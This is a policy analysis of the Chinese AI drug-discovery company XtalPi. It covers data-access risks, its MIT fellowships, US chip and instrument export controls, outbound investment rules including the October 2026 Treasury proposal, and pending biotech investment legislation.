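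It seems reasonable to assume that XtalPi could not refuse a determined request from Chinese intelligence for data it can access. The intelligence law requires agencies to respect people's rights, and the data law requires them to follow strict approval procedures, but a company in Shenzhen has little realistic prospect of challenging Chinese intelligence before an independent court. The United States can also compel its companies to hand over data, but a company can challenge the American government in such a court, as WuXi AppTec did over its Pentagon listing.

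Keeping the data on American servers would help only if nobody in China could open them. If a scientist in Shenzhen can log in, Chinese officials can tell that scientist to log in for them. An American subsidiary with sole control over access would protect the data better because it would be subject to US law, though its parent could still replace its managers.

This kind of separation works better for patient records than for molecules, because XtalPi's chemists in China cannot make a compound without knowing its structure. A client that buys XtalPi's robots for its own laboratory can keep more of its data at home, provided XtalPi's engineers have no remote access.

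Chinese officials are not publicly known to have demanded a client's data from XtalPi. This is only mildly reassuring, because the intelligence law also requires people to keep secret what they know of intelligence work. The possibility of compelled disclosure shows that XtalPi's clients face a risk, but not how large it is. A secret cancer target might interest a Chinese competitor more than a spy, and the American data rule does not protect it.

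### XtalPi's ties to MIT

XtalPi's founders met at MIT, and the company has stayed close to the university's chemistry department. Its chairman and co-founder, Wen Shuhao, joined the department's visiting committee, an outside panel that advises on teaching and research. XtalPi's *Dr. Wen Shuhao Appointed to MIT Visiting Committee* also lists members from Merck and Moderna for 2024, so a seat for a company executive is not unusual. Wen was the only member from mainland China. He said he hoped to use MIT's expertise to "invigorate China's scientific ecosystem" and contribute XtalPi's technical knowledge to MIT's research, a remark that would probably worry some people in Washington.

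XtalPi also hosted a delegation from MIT that included Troy Van Voorhis, the head of chemistry, and MIT's director of commercialisation partnerships. In the headline of an undated announcement of the visit, XtalPi said that it and MIT had forged a partnership, but in the text it reported only "strong interest in deepening collaboration" and described no agreement.

XtalPi has a formal tie to MIT through a donation that supports four or five graduate students a year in chemistry and chemical engineering, according to MIT Department of Chemistry's *XtalPi AI for Science Fellowships*. Each fellowship pays a student's tuition, benefits and stipend for one year. The first four fellows presented their work in May 2026, according to MIT Department of Chemistry's *Inaugural Class of XtalPi AI for Science Fellows present Virtual Symposium* (2026). Neither account mentions a research contract or a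 right for XtalPi to own or license the results.

Three MIT professors make up the programme's steering committee. The students work on their own topics, but these are closely related to XtalPi's business. For example, one of the first fellows worked on software that plans how to make a molecule, and a current fellow is using machine learning to design materials that remove pollutants.

Applicants must also describe how an automated chemistry laboratory could help their research and what it should be able to do. MIT says the answers do not affect who wins. If MIT shares the answers, they would be useful market research for a company that sells such laboratories.

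### Research security and the case for openness

Research security rules are meant to keep sensitive knowledge from reaching a rival state through collaboration. None of the main federal rules bans a gift like XtalPi's, but several require disclosure. Section 117 of the Higher Education Act has long required universities to report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year. Four full fellowships at MIT probably cost more than that, since tuition alone exceeds $60,000. However, the duty to report could depend on which XtalPi company made the gift. Universities with grants from the National Science Foundation must also report support of $50,000 or more from sources associated with China. Professors who apply for federal grants must disclose their other research funding, including funding from foreign sources.

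The bulk data rule would matter only if a project used data about people. It lets an American researcher share bulk 'omic data with a Chinese co-author on a paper if no money or other benefit changes hands, but prohibits taking a grant from a Chinese university on condition of sharing such data. The same would apply to a grant from XtalPi, but the fellows' published topics are in chemistry and do not appear to involve patient data. The BIOSECURE Act would not obviously block the gift either, even if the government designated XtalPi, because the company is paying the university.

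Critics of such ties worry about gaps in these rules. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee in June 2026 that China combines academic collaboration with spying and commercial investment to acquire American technology. At the same hearing, John Yang, who leads the civic group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). Other speakers warned that treating all researchers of Chinese descent as suspects would weaken American security.

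Yang's approach fits the MIT fellowships better. They fund research that MIT's chemists would normally publish, and XtalPi could read the papers whether or not it had paid for them. In return, XtalPi gains prestige, contact with possible recruits and perhaps an early look at new ideas. The early look carries the most risk, because an unpublished proposal can be worth more to a competitor than a finished paper. MIT could reduce that risk by keeping students' applications from XtalPi, but its description of the programme doesn't make clear whether it does.

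## Limits on chips, laboratory equipment and American investment

XtalPi also needs technology and capital that the United States can withhold. Its AI models run on powerful chips, its laboratories may use American instruments, and its early backers include Google. Export controls mostly apply to the seller, who needs a government licence to supply certain goods to a Chinese company, while outbound investment rules apply to the American investor. Neither set of rules stops a drug maker from paying XtalPi for its work.

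### What XtalPi needs computing for

XtalPi predicts a crystal structure by comparing the energies of many ways a molecule could pack. The calculations are largely independent, so the company can spread them over many ordinary processors. According to QuantumPharm, its founders saw in 2014 that the growth of cloud computing would make such work practical on a large scale. American chip controls target AI chips and don't cover most ordinary server processors.

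AI models train and run best on the chips that the controls cover. XtalPi's chemistry models probably need far fewer of these chips than a leading chatbot does. The company has collected over 500,000 records of real experiments, according to Leiphone's *晶泰科技发布AI4S原生操作系统 XtalPi Science* (2026), whereas developers train large language models on trillions of words.

Demand for computing power may be growing faster for AI agents. In July 2026 XtalPi launched XtalPi Science, a platform that lets outside organisations use its agents, models and robots. The agents use language models to plan work, choose among several hundred specialist tools and send experiments to the laboratory, so each new customer adds to computing costs. Nearly 200 organisations had applied for a trial by midday on launch day.

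It is unclear whose computers XtalPi uses. QuantumPharm's 2023 description of its platform mentioned "cloud supercomputing" without naming a provider. Tencent and Google both rent out computing power and have invested in XtalPi, but this does not show that XtalPi is their customer. A more recent clue is that Infinigence, a Chinese AI infrastructure company, joined an alliance that XtalPi formed around the platform, though this does not establish a supply contract either.

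### Buying, renting and using advanced chips

The US Commerce Department has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the requirement to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, wherever they take delivery. Its policy was to refuse nearly all applications. In January 2026 it began judging applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which was then a generation behind the best. Among other conditions, sellers must have the chips independently tested in the United States.

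Advanced chips were still among the exports the United States restricted in October 2026, according to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). Congress had considered going further with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made American chipmakers serve domestic buyers first. Lawmakers left it out of the December 2025 defence law, according to *2026 NDAA*, a briefing from USCBC, a trade association of American companies that do business in China.

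XtalPi could buy an H200 for its own machines in Shenzhen only from a seller with a licence. The same is true of its chemistry subsidiary in England, because the parent company is in China. XtalPi could buy Chinese chips instead, but this carries some legal risk. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using certain Huawei AI chips anywhere in the world could break American rules, because Huawei had probably obtained them in violation of export controls.

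Renting advanced chips is easier for XtalPi than buying them, because renting out time on a chip that stays outside China generally doesn't count as an export, as shipping the chip there would. XtalPi could, for example, rent chips in a data centre in Singapore, unless the provider knew that the work had a prohibited military or weapons use. If XtalPi rents from a provider in China, the controls may mean higher prices or longer waits. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department restrict this kind of remote access, though it still needed the Senate's approval.

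An American subsidiary of XtalPi could also use advanced chips inside the United States without an export licence, because the chips would not leave the country. It could generally send a finished model to Shenzhen, but sending one trained on American patients' data might break the Justice Department's data rule.

A Chinese-controlled company like XtalPi has lawful ways to use advanced chips even when it can't buy them freely. That would change if the Commerce Department put XtalPi on its Entity List, because suppliers would then need a licence to send it most American goods. XtalPi's business review for the first half of 2026, published that August, mentions no such restriction.

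### Biological laboratory instruments

In January 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to send two kinds of biological instrument to China. One is the high-end flow cytometer or cell sorter, which passes cells through a laser beam and measures many features of each. The other is a type of mass spectrometer that analyses whole proteins. Officials were concerned that they could generate detailed data for training biological AI models, with possible military uses.

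XtalPi's robots mainly do chemistry. Chemists use mass spectrometers to check that a reaction has made the right small molecule, but the export control generally doesn't cover routine machines for that job. XtalPi's antibody subsidiary, Ailux, is more likely to want a controlled instrument, because antibody researchers often use cell sorters to find the cells that make a promising antibody. It is not clear whether Ailux has a cell sorter advanced enough to need a licence.

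Danaher, an American company whose businesses make flow cytometers and mass spectrometers, also joined XtalPi's alliance. At least one major American supplier is therefore willing to work with XtalPi publicly, though its membership isn't evidence of what it has sold. Leiphone reported that XtalPi's chief scientific officer, Zhang Peiyu, credits China's hardware supply chain for the company's robotics. If the robots use mostly Chinese parts, American controls would have less effect on them than on the measuring instruments around them.

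### The investment rules now in force

The current outbound investment rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They ban some American investments in Chinese technology companies and require investors to report others, without a case-by-case review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. Investors must therefore classify each deal themselves. They reported only about 100 deals in about 21 months, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

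For AI companies, the category depends partly on the number of calculations used to train a model. An investor must report a deal if the company develops a model trained with more than 10^23 calculations. The deal is illegal above 10^25 calculations, or above 10^24 if the developer trained the model mainly on biological sequences such as DNA or proteins. The limit for illegal deals is lower for biological models because of concern that they could help someone design a dangerous agent.

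Suppose a Chinese company trains a protein model with 10 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) on 2 trillion tokens (small pieces of sequence). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The total is about 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23 operations. These figures are invented and are not estimates for any XtalPi model.

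An American investing privately in that company would have to report the deal but could go ahead. The model used about an eighth of the computing that would trigger the ban. A model of the same size would have to be trained on nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Real protein models have already used that much computing. ESM3, which the American company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took slightly more than 10^24 operations to train.

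The table shows how the computing thresholds apply to a private investment in a company with one model. The last column shows the effect of a rule the Treasury proposed in October 2026.

| Training operations | Main training data | Current computing test | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^22 | Protein sequences | No duty | Banned |
| 1.2 × 10^23 | Protein sequences | Must report | Banned |
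| 2 × 10^24 | Protein sequences | Banned | Banned |
| 2 × 10^24 | Ordinary text | Must report | Banned |
| 2 × 10^25 | Any | Banned | Banned |

XtalPi might fall under the current rules even if all its models are small. An investor must also report a deal with a company that develops AI intended for the "control of robotic systems". Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* points out that the rules do not define that phrase. Still, software that runs laboratory robots seems to fit it.

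The exception for publicly traded securities matters more to XtalPi than any threshold. It covers shares traded on a foreign exchange, so an American fund can buy XtalPi's shares in Hong Kong without reporting the purchase, provided the fund gets no more than the usual protections for a minority shareholder. A purchase that came with a board seat would not qualify. The exception also may not cover newly issued shares and convertible bonds if an investor acquires them directly from the company before they trade.

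### The October 2026 proposal

The December 2025 defence law, which contains the BIOSECURE Act, also contains the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The COINS Act gives the investment rules a basis in statute, adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies they cover, and lets the Treasury secretary add others. Its changes take effect only when the Treasury issues new regulations, which it must do by 13 March 2027, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

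The Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026. Secretary Scott Bessent used his new power to add biotechnology to it (*Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026)). The public can comment until 7 December. The current rules stay in force in the meantime, and the new ones would not be retroactive, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

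The proposal drops the computing thresholds and would ban covered investments in Chinese companies that develop any "super intelligence system", the administration's term for AI. Rhodium Group interprets the term to include agent software and industrial robots that run on a model. XtalPi develops AI models and agents, so this ban alone would almost certainly cover it.

The biotech provisions would probably cover XtalPi too. They apply to companies that use a biological system, or part of one, to "modify, enhance, produce or control" a pharmaceutical compound, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Researchers normally make antibodies in living cells, so Ailux's work fits this description well. Small molecules that robots make by ordinary chemistry fit it less well, but Rhodium Group also lists bioinformatics tools and laboratory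 automation among the banned fields.

Today, an American venture fund that bought a fifth of XtalPi's Ailux might only have to report the deal, but the proposal would make it illegal. Wiseman and Tang reported that the proposal excludes stock purchases, so the fund could still buy XtalPi's shares on the exchange. The proposal also excludes investments of $50,000 or less.

Liu (2026) writes in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* that drug makers would keep their licensing deals. The restrictions would affect equity deals much more. Barrie (2026) notes in *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt* that equity deals include the popular "NewCo" model, in which a Chinese biotech typically licenses a drug to a new company in exchange for cash and shares.

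The proposal would also ban deals that investors would otherwise only have to report, if the target or one of its affiliates is on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list or the future BIOSECURE list. This would change little for XtalPi, because the AI ban would already apply. Tencent's listing would matter only if Tencent counted as an affiliate of XtalPi, and a small minority stake would not normally make it one.

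American investment rules already bar US citizens and permanent residents who work for foreign companies from directing investments that Americans are banned from making. Under the proposal, they would also have to report any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. XtalPi buys stakes in other technology companies, so an executive with an American passport or green card could have to withdraw from some of its investment decisions.

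Supporters of limits on American investment argue that money can build up a rival's military capabilities just as exported technology can. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made this case to Wiseman and Tang. The argument is stronger for a start-up that needs an American investor's money and contacts than for XtalPi, which already has large cash reserves. European and other foreign companies may take the deals that Americans must refuse. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules for this reason.

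### The Biotech Investment National Security Act

Some members of Congress want to restrict licensing as well. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Biotech Investment National Security Act of 2026* (2026), which John Moolenaar and Debbie Dingell introduced on 2 June, would add biotechnology to the COINS Act itself. Pete Ricketts and Elissa Slotkin introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biotech Investment National Security Act of 2026* (2026) on 6 August. Both bills went to committee. In June the House Rules Committee was due to consider the measure as one of more than 1,100 proposed amendments to the next defence law, according to BioCentury's *House committee to vote on China investment and in-licensing restrictions* (2026).

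The bill adds biotechnology to both the banned and the reportable categories of investment and gives the Treasury a year to define the field further. Its definition includes "drug discovery platforms", which describes XtalPi's business almost exactly, so the bill would cover private American investment in the company.

It would also treat "licensing a prohibited technology from a covered foreign person" as a regulated transaction. Lilly's right to use Ailux's design platform for its own research looks like such a licence. DoveTree's agreement could also qualify if the company licenses its drugs from XtalPi. A simple order for a crystal prediction looks more like buying a service, so it would probably fall outside the clause. Treasury's definitions would settle most of these questions.

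The sponsors say in the bill that licensing deals between Western drug makers and Chinese biotechs totalled about $136 billion in 2025. Such deals were worth $93 billion in the first five months of 2026, 87% more than a year earlier, according to HSBC figures cited in *China AI drug-design deals swell as US scrutiny mounts* (Zhang, 2026). But totals like these usually include milestone payments, as DoveTree's headline figure does, so $136 billion probably greatly overstates the money that reached China.

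In the House Select Committee on China's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the Treasury's proposal as "an important step". The proposal would do much of what his bill seeks to do about investment. The rest of the bill is more dangerous for XtalPi, because the company's American revenue comes from drug makers rather than shareholders.

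### How the concern about Chinese AI models differs

In November 2026, two House committees raised a different concern, about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a joint report published through the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they examined the use of these models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes a coding tool. The chairmen argue that a company can adapt and rename such a model and build it into other products, so customers never learn where it came from. They also accuse Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models, an accusation the House Homeland Security Committee explains in the report's foreword.

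A drug maker that hires XtalPi knows who its supplier is. It can test the molecule or prediction it receives in its own laboratory, and regulators require extensive evidence before the drug reaches patients. A molecule cannot contain the kind of hidden behaviour that the committees fear in software. The greater risk is that the client's secrets reach Shenzhen. This risk can be smaller with an open-weight model, because a company can run the model on its own computers and send nothing to the developer.

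The two concerns overlap because low prices can lead American companies to depend on Chinese suppliers that are hard to replace. They would overlap further if American drug makers adopted XtalPi Science, because its agents would then help plan research inside those companies. Customers would have good reason to ask which language model the agents use. XtalPi offers to install the platform on a client's own systems, which would help protect the client's secrets, but the client would still need to ask about the model.

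### What XtalPi has said

Beyond its general warnings to investors, XtalPi does not appear to have commented publicly on the Treasury's proposal, the Biotech Investment National Security Act or its supply of chips. At the July launch, its chairman, Wen Shuhao, said that the next stage of competition in AI would not be just about consuming computing power. He was promoting robotic laboratories, but his view is consistent with a business that needs good experimental data at least as much as the fastest chips.

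XtalPi has said little about American investment beyond the limits on American share sales in its listing application. Those limits came from securities law and were unrelated to China policy. It is unclear how much of the money it has raised since then came from Americans, but the company could probably manage without private American investment for several years.
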